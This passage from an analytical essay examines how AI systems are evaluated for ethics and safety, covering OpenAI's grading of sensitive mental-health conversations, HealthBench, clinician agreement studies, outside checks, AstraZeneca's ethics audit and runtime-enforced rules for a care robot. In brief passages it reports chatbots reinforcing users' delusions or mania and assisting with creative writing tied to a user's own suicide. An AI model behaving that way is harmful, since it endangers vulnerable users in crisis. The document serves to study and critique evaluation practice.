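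Errors like these also affect estimates of how much the model has improved. Suppose ChatGPT replied badly in 10% of the 1,350 real cases before an update and in 3.5% afterwards, a 65% reduction. If the grader also wrongly marked 1% of replies in the 9,985 false alarms as bad, it would count about 235 bad replies before the update and 147 after, an apparent reduction of only 37%. The 150 missed conversations could instead make the improvement look too large, because the estimate would exclude them and they probably contain the least explicit signs, which the model may also be worst at recognising.

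OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published about two weeks after the main report, shows how monitoring works in practice. It includes early measurements from A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions of the model. OpenAI warns that these measurements have wide error bars. At a rate of 0.15%, a group with 100,000 conversations would include only 150 relevant ones. If 15 of them received a bad reply under the old version and 20 under the new one, the new version would look a third worse, but chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about one time in four.

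The hard tests and the live measurements sometimes gave different results. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard tests but better in live use, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live improvement. Both results can be correct, because the hard tests use very long conversations that already contain undesired replies from earlier models, while live measurements reflect what users currently write. A company that monitored only one could miss a decline in the other.

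### HealthBench: physicians write criteria and a model applies them

OpenAI had already divided the work differently in HealthBench, a test of AI answers to health questions that it released in May 2025. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), 262 physicians practising in 60 countries helped build it, and each of its 5,000 conversations has its own physician-written criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether a reply meets each criterion.

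A reply earns points for content the physicians wanted and loses points for content they wanted it to avoid. Its score is the resulting total as a share of the maximum possible. In an invented case, asking directly about suicidal thoughts might earn seven points and naming a crisis line three, while promising that the feeling will pass by morning might lose five. A reply that did the first two would score 10 out of 10, and one that did all three would score 5 out of 10. Reviewers can trace a low score to a specific fault, which they could not do with a single verdict of "undesirable". Physicians write the criteria once, and the model can apply them to any number of new systems.

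The method depends on how well the model applies the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data that OpenAI released for checking this, which contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 pairs of a reply and a criterion. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages it over the two answers, "met" and "not met". Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), outside researchers repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707.

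Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time in both comparisons. It can therefore substitute for an additional physician grader, but the physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases, and no grader can agree with all of them on those.

Matching physicians on average also does not guarantee that a grader will score a system correctly. *MeditronFO* (2026) used a different grader, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698 on the same data, compared with 0.672 for the physicians. Yet this grader scored one model 11.6 points higher on the hardest questions than OpenAI had reported, and 6.4 points lower on the criteria shared across conversations. A company could therefore change its published result considerably by switching between graders that both passed the check.

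The check also covers only 34 shared criteria. Most HealthBench criteria, and about 85% of those used in *Does the Citation Matter?*, each apply to only one conversation. The check gives no direct evidence of how well a model applies these single-conversation criteria.

Some of the disagreement among physicians may be avoidable. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. Giving reviewers more background would help, though probably not much, because missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation.

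OpenAI published this kind of check for HealthBench, but its report on sensitive conversations gives no comparable figure for the grader, so readers cannot tell whether clinicians would also have accepted the 92% of replies that the grader accepted.

### How far mental health experts agree

Researchers outside OpenAI have found anything from poor to good agreement among clinicians. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, the study of mental health experts who held different views of what AI should do, found the lowest. Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session on using the scales consistently. The intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Agreement was worse on suicide and self-harm than on attention disorders,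 where less is at stake.

The psychiatrists differed most over whether ChatGPT and similar models made their limits clear. One scored 92% of the replies a 2 because they did not explicitly remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy. Both had understood the scale, so further training in it would not resolve the disagreement, and averaging their scores would produce a standard that neither held.

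*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) also found weak agreement among 27 clinicians who rated single exchanges. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), three clinicians who reviewed chatbot conversations about adolescents' mental health reached better agreement after two practice sessions, but still differed over when a criterion applied.

Bentley and colleagues report the best result. Six clinicians used a 30-item form to rate 90 simulated conversations with chatbots, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Many items concern specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts.

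| Study | What experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whether a reply was desirable | 71–77%, not corrected for chance |
| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | Single replies, on eight scales | ICC 0.09–0.30 |
| *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* | How concerning a single exchange was | ICC 0.31 |
| *SAFE-Teen* | Which criteria applied, and whether the chatbot met them | Krippendorff's alpha 0.55 |
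| Bentley and colleagues | Whole conversations, using a detailed form | Krippendorff's alpha 0.77 |

The measures differ, so the table gives only a rough ranking. It suggests that experts agree more when they check for specific behaviour than when they rate a quality such as empathy. But the six clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the form and employs the study's authors, and they received feedback after every 30 conversations. Clinicians from different employers might agree less. Even in this group, the most common disagreement was between one clinician who saw best practice and another who saw a high potential for harm.

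A detailed form also helped automated grading. Four language models using it came close to the clinicians' consensus, with alphas between 0.77 and 0.82. They were less reliable where clinicians saw a high potential for harm, missing between 15% and 23% of those ratings.

This evidence casts more doubt on the level of safety OpenAI reports than on whether safety rose or fell between models. A strict clinician will fault more replies from every model, but this bias largely cancels out if the same clinicians rate both models without knowing which is which. OpenAI does not say whether its review worked this way.

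### What OpenAI controlled, and why

OpenAI selected the clinicians, wrote the guides, chose the test conversations and decided which figures to publish. Neither its report nor the addendum includes the full guides or the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Amsterdam, by contrast, ran tests designed by journalists on its welfare data.

The company's reasons for its approach are mostly sound. It uses hard tests because relevant conversations are too rare to rely on live measurements alone, and difficult cases show progress more precisely than typical ones. It measures disagreement among clinicians to learn where professional opinions differ. It also warns that later figures may not be comparable, since its guides and methods will change. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold users' conversations, but not the guides or the ratings of invented conversations.

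OpenAI's later *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses some of the gaps, covering risk that builds up over a long conversation or across several. ChatGPT can now draw on short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs, and clinicians advised on when to create them and how long to use them. In internal tests of long conversations, safe replies improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases, though the company again gave no starting rate.

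OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open benchmark the company developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It covers everyday conversations as well as emergencies, because earlier evaluations had focused on emergencies and used broad, preset criteria. Others can use the published benchmark to test OpenAI's models, though the company still mostly decided what it contains.

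### Outside checks

The research organisation Transluce published the largest outside check in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several developers, and worked with over 30 clinical experts to define 14 behaviours to assess. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model, while a group of older models that included GPT-4o did so in 69% to 82%. These results support the clinicians' finding that OpenAI's newer models improved on GPT-4o, but they are not a test of the claimed 65% to 80% reduction in real traffic.

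Transluce also found remaining problems, especially when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still help with creative writing when details suggested it might be about the user's own suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about real use. Transluce published a template of its legal agreements with the developers so readers can judge how much the arrangement limited its independence.

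*K-Bench* (2026), another benchmark of high-risk mental health conversations, likewise found that current models can perform very well. Its developers compared their simulated patients with real conversations between people and AI. This is a useful precaution because the clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study found its simulated users' communication only somewhat realistic.

Tests of the product around the model were less favourable. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the teenage version of ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" after tests with more than 4,000 prompts. OpenAI had promised to notify parents of dangerous chats, but testers who explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts on parent-linked accounts triggered no alerts. Clinicians who rate only the text of replies would miss this failure because it lies in what the company does after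 a message arrives.

### Whether better replies help users

None of these evaluations followed real users to see what they did next. The psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* saw this as a basic limit of rating replies. One said a reply telling someone they are doing fine might feel supportive at the time but delay treatment for years. Another pointed out that the same reply could suit one patient and harm another, and that raters have to imagine who is reading it.

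To test the effect on users, OpenAI could randomly assign two styles of reply, both of which clinicians consider safe, then ask consenting users weeks later whether they had contacted a friend, a doctor or a crisis service. These conversations are rare, but finding enough participants would be feasible. If 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning and one in ten of them agreed to take part, 1,000 participants would require about 6.7 million users, less than 1% of the more than one billion people who use ChatGPT each week. Deciding whom to invite would be harder. With the detector in the example above, nearly nine out of ten invitations would go to people who had shown no such signs, and the people most at risk might be the least likely to answer.

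## AstraZeneca: a year inside an ethics audit

An ethics-based audit can assess whether an organisation's conduct is consistent with its stated ethical principles, rather than rating a system's output as OpenAI's clinicians did. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) is one of the few inside accounts of such an audit. It follows AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company based in Cambridge in the UK, for a year as the company prepared for the audit and went through it. AstraZeneca then had more than 76,000 employees and was using AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects by severity.

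### From five principles to an outside audit

AstraZeneca's board published five principles for data and AI in November 2020, after more than six months of drafting and consultation. Spreading them through the company took another year. Because AstraZeneca is decentralised, it let each business area develop its own procedures as long as these fitted the principles. It supported them with four company-wide initiatives:

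- a compliance document that broke each principle down into more concrete statements
- a "Responsible AI Playbook", an online collection of guidance on developing, testing and deploying AI systems
- a board to review high-risk uses of AI, and an internal advisory service that gave teams ethical guidance and monitored their projects
- an audit by an outside firm.

The compliance document was supposed to turn principles into something staff could act on. The table gives one of its statements for each principle.

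| Principle | Statement, in outline | What an auditor would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Private and secure | The company uses AI systems designed for security | Which attacks a system should withstand |
| Explainable and transparent | The company is open about its systems' uses, strengths and limitations | Whom it should tell, and in how much detail |
| Fair | The company endeavours to use robust, inclusive datasets | Which groups the data should cover, and how well |
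| Accountable | Governance is proportional to a system's impact and risk | How to grade impact and risk |
| Human-centric and socially beneficial | Humans oversee the system | Who can intervene, and when |

None of these statements has a criterion attached, and some would be hard to fail. A team that looked for inclusive data and found none could still say it had endeavoured to use them. The company partly filled the gap in the fourth row. It graded systems as low, medium or high risk, depending on the harm they could do and how far they made decisions without human judgement, and expected more oversight for the riskier ones.

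### How the researchers studied the company

Mökander and Floridi relied mainly on participant observation, in which researchers join in an organisation's activities while recording them. For 12 months they attended weekly meetings, read working documents and took notes. Some meetings were internal, with staff preparing for the audit or discussing its results, and in others the auditors questioned staff. All the meetings took place online because of the pandemic.

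They also interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, some more than once, and asked interviewees to suggest others. To put people at ease, they took notes instead of recording the conversations. They then labelled passages in the notes by theme to find recurring points.

This design let the researchers see decisions as people made them, which interviews alone would not have allowed. But without recordings, nobody can check the quotations. Finding interviewees through other interviewees also tends to miss people who had little to do with the audit. Their views would have been useful, since parts of the company still did not know about the compliance document when the audit took place.

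The researchers were not fully independent of AstraZeneca. Mökander (2023) explains in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* that AstraZeneca funded his doctoral studentship under the same agreement with the University of Oxford that gave him access to the company's staff and documents. The university administered the money, and Mökander told the people he worked with that the research would be critical.

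These precautions limit direct pressure, but the relationship was still close. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022) describe the same roll-out in *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, and three of the five co-authors worked in the AstraZeneca office that developed the playbook. They write that their team "helped guide and coordinate" the work, though a footnote gives the employees the leading role and describes the two academics as observers. Neither the company nor its partners had much reason to exaggerate the problems, so the problems these accounts report are more convincing than their conclusion that the effort was worthwhile.

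### An audit with no model tests

AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the audit, and a large professional services firm carried it out in the last quarter of 2021. The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance of AI, then looked in depth at selected projects that built or used AI systems. They interviewed managers and developers and read a sample of documents.

This made it a process audit, which examines how an organisation develops and manages its systems. A technical audit examines the systems themselves, for example by reviewing code or checking a model's outputs for many inputs. AstraZeneca's auditors did not review code or datasets in detail, and did not test any models. This surprised some staff. One said of the questions about assumptions and documentation, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

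The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 hours of employees' time, equivalent to between three and four people working full-time. The company also paid the auditors. About four full-time staff had worked on AI governance during 2020 and 2021.

Mökander and Floridi argue that companies have good reason to bear such costs because problems are cheaper to fix early. They cite an estimate that fixing a software bug during testing can cost up to 15 times as much as fixing it during design. The estimate has little relevance to this audit, which did not involve checking software for bugs.

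### What got in the way

AstraZeneca had to decide which of its systems counted as AI before anyone could audit them. Its internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would let risky systems go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians worried that a broad one would add bureaucracy to well-established methods. One manager objected, "We are not doing any AI projects," and described the team's work as large-scale analysis with standard statistical techniques.

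AstraZeneca used examples instead of a precise definition to show what its rules covered. They did not cover an ordinary statistical test during data analysis, but they did cover an automated test that helped assign patients to different arms of a clinical trial.

Examples help a team decide whether the rules apply to its own system, but the company still had no complete list of its systems, so the auditors depended on the business areas to choose projects for in-depth review. Suppose a company has 100 AI systems and ten of them have a serious flaw in their documentation. If auditors pick ten systems at random, they have about a two in three chance of including at least one flawed system. If managers pick the ten, nobody can calculate the chance, and managers have a reason to offer their best projects.

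The business areas also had different ideas of risk. Many people in research and development worked with patients or their data, and thought mainly of harm to patients. Staff in the commercial division, which handles sales, usually thought of financial or contractual risk. So the same system could receive different grades depending on who assessed it.

Mökander and Floridi suggest using the same standards across the company to check legal compliance, while adapting open-ended risk questions to each area. The companion paper casts some doubt on using the same standards, because laws differ between countries and sectors. Adapting the questions makes the areas harder to compare.

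Suppliers' data caused a problem much like the one in the Norwegian marketplace. The auditors asked how teams had collected and cleaned their training data, but neither the auditors nor AstraZeneca could fully inspect the data behind vendors' systems. One participant had asked an external partner for access "but without success". Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company's rules apply in practice only to systems it builds itself, managers may outsource the riskier projects. They recommend adding ethical criteria to purchasing decisions and to contracts with research partners.

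Preparing for the audit changed how people behaved. Managers talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas set up procedures so they would have something to show the auditors. Mökander and Floridi regard this as a benefit. But several interviewees worried that the audit was taking up too much attention, and one had to remind colleagues that the aim was "to do the right thing". The preparation also meant that the auditors saw the company when it was paying unusual attention to ethics. An unannounced visit a year later would have given better evidence of whether the new procedures lasted.

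The auditors preferred open questions to yes-or-no checklists. They asked, for instance, what evidence could show that a system was fair. According to one auditor, the most useful information came from listening to the answers and asking follow-up questions. Mökander and Floridi found the discussions most productive when company experts and auditors debated how to measure a property of a particular model.

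This fits the experience in Fryslân, where open discussion raised issues that a list of rights had not. But nobody gave the same AstraZeneca teams a checklist for comparison, and the auditor was praising its own method. Open questions also make inter-rater reliability harder to achieve, because two auditors may follow up on different answers and reach different conclusions about the same project.

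### What a process audit can and cannot establish

Mökander and Floridi conclude that a process audit can support claims about a company's management systems, but not about the effects that its AI systems have over time. The difference is clearer for a specific case, such as a model that helps select patients for a trial:

| Claim | Process audit | Technical audit |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a procedure for checking training data | Interviews and documents can confirm it | Provides little evidence |
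| The team followed the procedure for this model | Project records can support it | The data may reveal obvious omissions |
| The model is equally accurate for men and women | Can only confirm that the team reported such a result | Can test it directly |
| Patients benefit from the model over several years | Provides no direct evidence | A single test cannot show it |

Companies are more willing to allow process audits because they require less access to confidential data and code. These audits can also lead to better procedures, which can improve future systems. Assurance, by contrast, covers both how a system was built and what it does, at several points in its life.

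Amsterdam's welfare model shows that good procedures can still lead to poor results. A process auditor would have found much to approve of just before the live pilot, but the pilot missed all its goals. A technical audit might not have predicted the failure either, because the city's own tests of the reweighted model had been encouraging.

The AstraZeneca study is similarly limited in that it provides good evidence of how feasible an audit is, but not of how effective it is. Mökander and Floridi chose to describe the difficulties of auditing rather than measure its effects on AI systems. They also do not report what the auditors concluded about how well the company followed its principles.

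Their advice that audits are most effective when they build on existing procedures is therefore a plausible interpretation of what they saw and heard, not a measured result. One employee said that working with the governance team "gave me new points to consider" when developing an AI system, but without further evidence this doesn't show that the system improved.

AstraZeneca could have tested this by auditing some business areas in 2021 and the others a year later, in random order. Before the second round, researchers could have compared how many projects in the audited and unaudited areas tested their models for differences between patient groups, and how large those differences were. Staff in the unaudited areas might have started preparing early, which would have made the audit's effect look smaller, but the comparison would still have been more informative than observing one audit.

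The companion paper questions whether companies can quantify ethical success at all, partly because people start to aim at the measure instead of the goal. It suggests using indicators to start discussions about design, which is sensible but leaves a company unable to say whether the audit was worth 2,000 hours.

### How typical was AstraZeneca?

*The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) reports interviews with 34 people who worked in AI ethics auditing at 23 organisations in seven countries. The interviews took place between April and August 2022, soon after AstraZeneca's audit, which makes them a useful comparison. Ten of the organisations audited only governance, five audited only algorithms, and four did both. The other four provided assessment software. AstraZeneca's auditors mostly audited governance.

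AstraZeneca's audit was meant for internal decision-makers, and Schiff and colleagues found that almost all audit reports were also for internal use. Most auditors dealt mainly with technical staff, executives and risk specialists, and seldom consulted the public or vulnerable groups. Accounts of AstraZeneca's audit similarly describe meetings with managers and developers and do not mention patients taking part.

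Measures of success were also weak. Some interviewees had never thought about how to tell whether an audit had succeeded. Others counted a finished report or a client's adoption of their recommendations as success. Auditors who worked on models sometimes had firmer evidence. One said that a client's model had "far less disparate impact" (much smaller differences in outcomes between groups) after the auditor removed 20 features and adjusted the model's settings.

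Incomplete lists of AI systems seem to have been common. Many companies had poor records of their models and data, and one external auditor said that clients were "nowhere near ready to perform audits".

AstraZeneca was less typical in other respects. It audited itself against its own voluntary principles, whereas most interviewees named regulation as a reason for companies to commission audits. Checking models and managing risk were the two most common activities reported in the interview study. AstraZeneca's auditors also asked about all five principles, while many other auditors concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability.

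The two studies differ most on how close auditors should be to their clients. Mökander and Floridi see it as an advantage that auditors and companies can work together to improve procedures. Several auditors in the interview study worried that they were really consultants, and some external firms hoped that one job would lead to another. Cooperation probably gives auditors better information and makes their advice more useful, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust a favourable verdict.

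Schiff and colleagues' evidence has limits too. They contacted 100 people, found partly through LinkedIn and personal networks, and the 34 who agreed to take part may have been unusually committed to the field. These participants did almost all of their work for private companies and were describing their own practice. That makes their frankness about its weaknesses more credible, but the study did not check how they carried out any particular audit.

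### The choices that developers make every day

Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, uses AstraZeneca as an example in criticising ethics-based audits, which start from fixed principles and take place after developers have made most of the important choices. Interviews and official documents then give a tidied-up history that omits the options developers rejected and why.

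To show what audits miss, Wu spent October to December 2023 observing an AI lab in Belgrade that belonged to a foundation working on diplomacy. The lab was building a system to summarise international conferences and answer questions about them. Its developers consulted a linguist, who divided conversations into questions and answers, and a debater, who divided answers into main points and supporting facts. The linguist's and debater's ideas of a conversation therefore shaped what the system selected to report.

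In another example, the lab's manager worried that the chatbot searched speeches for short passages similar in meaning to a user's question and left out their wider context. A passage in which Donald Trump called for a border wall might express official US policy or only a personal view, depending on whether he was president at the time. The manager treated this as a performance problem, but Wu argues it was also an ethical one, because it could mislead users about a country's position. Users could check the chatbot's answers by clicking a button that showed the source passages.

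Wu proposes an ethnographic audit trail. An ethnographer, a researcher who studies people by spending time among them, would work inside the lab and keep a chronological record of its decisions, including who influenced them and which alternatives the team rejected. Software automatically records changes to code, but not the discussions behind them. Auditors could use the ethnographer's record as evidence. The ethnographer could also encourage developers to discuss ethical issues as they arose.

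The criticism is only partly fair to AstraZeneca. Its auditors did ask how and why teams had built particular systems, though they still depended on what people remembered and had written down. Wu also writes that the auditor turned the principles into checkable statements, but according to Mökander and Floridi, the company did this itself in its compliance document. A different concern is that the company wrote the standard it was judged by.

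The Belgrade study also doesn't show that an ordinary audit would have missed these choices, because nobody audited the lab for comparison. The manager often brought up the chatbot's problem with context, so a good interviewer might well have heard about it. The linguist's influence would have been easier to overlook, because nobody saw it as an ethical issue.

Wu acknowledges that the method is untested, expensive and hard to scale, and recommends it mainly for new, fast-moving or high-stakes fields such as health. Labs may also refuse access. Wu was a paid intern at the foundation and could write some code, which helped, but an observer who is useful to a team may find it harder to criticise that team. Evaluators would still need criteria to judge from a detailed record whether a system met a requirement. The record might be most useful for validation, by revealing that a team had interpreted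 a principle in a way that the people affected would reject.

### Ethics auditing since 2021

During AstraZeneca's audit, the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. It has since become law, but according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), the EU agreed in June 2026 to postpone the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They will now apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Many audits will therefore remain voluntary for longer.

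The rules for auditors have become somewhat clearer. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets out who may audit and certify AI management systems. It covers auditors' impartiality but does not address the evidence behind their conclusions. In September 2026 the UK published a toolkit for managing AI risks in the public sector, along with a plan to make outside evaluation of AI more professional.

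Research has been slower to produce tested methods. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed publications on auditing AI as part of larger systems and found more than 28 approaches covering 33 qualities. More than 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals, and over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes stricter rules for the companies developing the most advanced AI. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Reports would state the audit's scope, conclusions and reasoning, and outsiders would get at least a summary. The published study of AstraZeneca's audit does not even name the auditor, because of a confidentiality agreement with the researchers.

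## A care robot: rules reviewed by experts and enforced in operation

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote ethics requirements for a single robot in a form that software can evaluate, asked four experts to review them, and built a program that makes the robot follow them while it works. They call the approach SLEEC@run.time. AstraZeneca's auditors, by contrast, compared a whole company's practices with broad statements and did not test any models.

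### Rules with exceptions

In the study's scenario, a humanoid robot at a rehabilitation centre helps patients with diabetes keep to a diet and an exercise programme. The robot shows exercises on its screen, counts repetitions with a camera, reminds patients to eat and calls staff when something goes wrong. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends the robot data on heart rate, activity and glucose.

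A SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rule specifies what a system must do in a given situation and lists the exceptions. It has the form "when this happens, then do that, unless something else is true, in which case do another thing". In the standard example, a nursing-home resident asks a robot to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless the resident is undressed, in which case it should leave them closed and explain why. If the resident is also highly distressed, it should open them after all. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) translates this example into logic.

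This form suits ethics requirements because it makes trade-offs explicit. Each exception in the curtain rule settles one conflict, whereas a principle such as "respect privacy and autonomy" gives a robot no guidance when the two conflict.

De Sanctis and colleagues wrote the rules using a method that Townsend and colleagues published in 2022. They listed the relevant principles, looked for where the robot's abilities might affect those principles, drafted default rules, and added exceptions as they found conflicts. The final set has nine rules with 23 clauses, counting each default and each exception as one clause. One rule, for example, covers patients who ask for food outside mealtimes. By default, the robot explains why they cannot eat yet, but if their glucose is low, it gives them an approved snack and informs a nurse.

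### The exercise rule

The rule that De Sanctis and colleagues use as their main example applies during training sessions.

| Part of the rule | Condition | What the robot does | Value served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The patient is not exercising | Shows the next exercise after a minute's rest | Beneficence (doing the patient good) |
| First exception | The patient did fewer repetitions than expected | Encourages the patient | Beneficence |
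| Second exception | The robot has already encouraged the patient | Asks on its screen how the patient wants to continue | Autonomy and dignity, at some cost to beneficence |
| Third exception | The exercises have caused a physical problem | Tells the patient that the session is suspended and alerts a nurse | Avoiding harm, dignity and explainability, at some cost to beneficence |

Several conditions can hold at once, so the rule needs an order of priority. De Sanctis and colleagues write that the last exception takes priority, but their formal definition is narrower, because an exception counts only if all the earlier ones also hold. Call the default condition C₀ and the exceptions C₁, C₂ and C₃. The robot then chooses as follows:

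- C₀ and not C₁: show the next exercise
- C₀ and C₁, but not C₂: encourage the patient
- C₀, C₁ and C₂, but not C₃: ask the patient
- C₀, C₁, C₂ and C₃: suspend the session and alert a nurse

Another group working on SLEEC rules defines the priority differently. Under the definition in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026), the robot follows the outermost exception that is true, regardless of the earlier ones. The table applies both definitions to a patient who has stopped exercising.

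| Too few repetitions | Already encouraged | Physical problem | De Sanctis and colleagues | Calinescu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next exercise | Next exercise |
| Yes | No | No | Encourage | Encourage |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask the patient | Ask the patient |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alert a nurse | Alert a nurse |
| No | Yes | No | Next exercise | Ask the patient |
| Yes | No | Yes | Encourage | Alert a nurse |
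| No | No | Yes | Next exercise | Alert a nurse |
| No | Yes | Yes | Next exercise | Alert a nurse |

The definitions give different results in four of the eight cases, three of which involve a patient with a physical problem. Under the study's definition, a patient who completes every repetition but injures a shoulder on the last one is shown another exercise a minute later. The definitions agree in the curtain example, where a dressed resident gets open curtains whether or not they are distressed.

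De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order deliberately, so that the robot would react in proportion and distinguish a patient who lacks motivation from one who is hurt before it interrupts a session. They add that the robot's ordinary software, outside the SLEEC rules, should deal with severe physical problems. That division is reasonable, but it leaves moderate problems uncovered. Since tasks that come from the rules override those the robot had already planned, the developers would also have to make sure that an order to show the next exercise could not cancel a call for help.

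The mealtime rule has the same weakness. Under its last exception, the robot alerts a nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), but only if the patient is also in REM sleep. By this rule alone, a patient who is awake and at risk gets a reminder to eat.

Someone reading these rules in plain English would probably expect a nurse in all of these cases. Researchers have not settled the logic of "unless" either. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) argues that treating "unless" as an inclusive "or" leads to inconsistencies. Expert reviewers should therefore see both the wording of the rule and what the robot would do in each combination of conditions.

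### The enforcement loop

The enforcement program runs alongside the robot's own software and repeats the same steps throughout a session. Suppose a patient stops after six of ten push-ups:

1. The program collects readings from the robot, such as the camera's count of six, and converts them into the conditions that the rules use. "Fewer repetitions than expected" becomes true.
2. It sends the changed conditions to a rule engine, which holds the rules as a formal model and evaluates them.
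3. The engine returns an obligation, the action that the rules require. Here it is to encourage the patient.
4. The program translates the obligation into tasks that the robot can perform, such as speaking a sentence.
5. The robot carries out the tasks, ahead of whatever it had planned.
6. The program logs what happened, so that an administrator can inspect it later.

The first step contains some of the most important decisions. For example, one rule depends on whether a room is "too warm". The rule's wording gives no temperature, but the formal model sets the limit at 26 °C.

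Staff can also replace the rules while the robot is running by uploading a new model to the engine. A centre could respond to an incident within hours without changing the robot's other software, or adapt the rules to a different group of patients. But someone would need to check each new version carefully. If staff added "unless the patient has chest pain" to the end of the exercise rule, then under the study's definition the exception would apply only when the patient had done too few repetitions, had already been encouraged and had another physical problem. A separate rule for chest pain would be safer, provided the exercise rule could not trigger a conflicting order at the same time.

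### Who reviewed the rules

The four reviewers were academics who had published on SLEEC approaches. De Sanctis and colleagues recruited them by convenience sampling, selecting people who were easy to reach. According to the study's *Replication Package*, the team also considered the reviewers' availability and whether they had worked with the team before.

Two of the researchers interviewed the experts individually for 60 to 90 minutes each. For every rule, they asked whether it would prevent or reduce unethical behaviour, whether the team had linked it to the right principles, and whether its labels (social, legal and so on) were correct. At the end they asked whether any rules were missing. The team revised the rules as the interviews went on, so later experts reviewed a version that earlier ones had influenced.

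The experts generally considered the rules correct but also improved them. The rule for starting a session originally had an exception for physical discomfort. After comments from two experts, the team replaced this with an exception for a patient who wants the door closed for privacy when the room is too warm. In that case, the robot asks permission to keep the door open. One of these experts also proposed two rules specifying what the robot does if the patient agrees or refuses. The other helped create a rule for patients who complain of tiredness. Three of the nine final rules came at least partly from the interviews.

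All four experts worked in computing, with specialities in logic-based AI, software testing, formal verification and privacy technology. One was still a PhD candidate. They were well qualified to find contradictions between rules, but they included no patients, nurses, doctors, physiotherapists or lawyers. Calinescu and colleagues recommend involving ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users when writing such rules.

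A nurse might have added an exception for low blood sugar to the rule about tiredness. Under this rule, if a patient complains of being tired while exercising, the robot encourages the patient, unless the patient prefers to exercise in silence, in which case it does nothing. In someone with diabetes, tiredness during exercise can be a sign of low blood sugar. The rule doesn't account for this, although the robot receives glucose data and uses it in the rule about snacks.

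### A dispute over sharing data

The experts disagreed most notably about requests for a patient's training or medical data. By default, the robot shares the data with whoever asks. If the patient has not consented or the requester is not authorised, the robot refuses and explains why.

De Sanctis and colleagues originally linked this exception to autonomy because it depends on the patient's consent. One expert argued that the exception reflects a legal requirement and does not promote autonomy. Two others thought it protects autonomy. The fourth pointed out that the rule affects two people, the patient and the person asking, and that a principle might apply to only one of them.

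The final version follows the first expert and removes autonomy from the exception, which now serves the patient's privacy and gives the other person an explanation. The paper does not explain why one expert's argument outweighed the view of the other two. A two-to-one majority would not have been a good reason to keep autonomy, but the decision needed some justification, particularly as the two positions are compatible. A law can require consent precisely because consent lets people decide what happens to their data.

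The robot refuses the request under either interpretation, but the choice of interpretation affects later evaluation. An evaluator who regards the exception as a legal requirement might check only that the centre has a valid consent form for every patient. One who regards it as protecting autonomy would also ask whether patients understood the form, could change their minds, and could share data with a physiotherapist but not with a relative.

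A panel like the one in Fryslân could have recorded both views. De Sanctis and colleagues included only one in their final table, but they published the interview transcripts and successive versions of the rules, so outsiders can trace the disagreement.

### What a perfect score means

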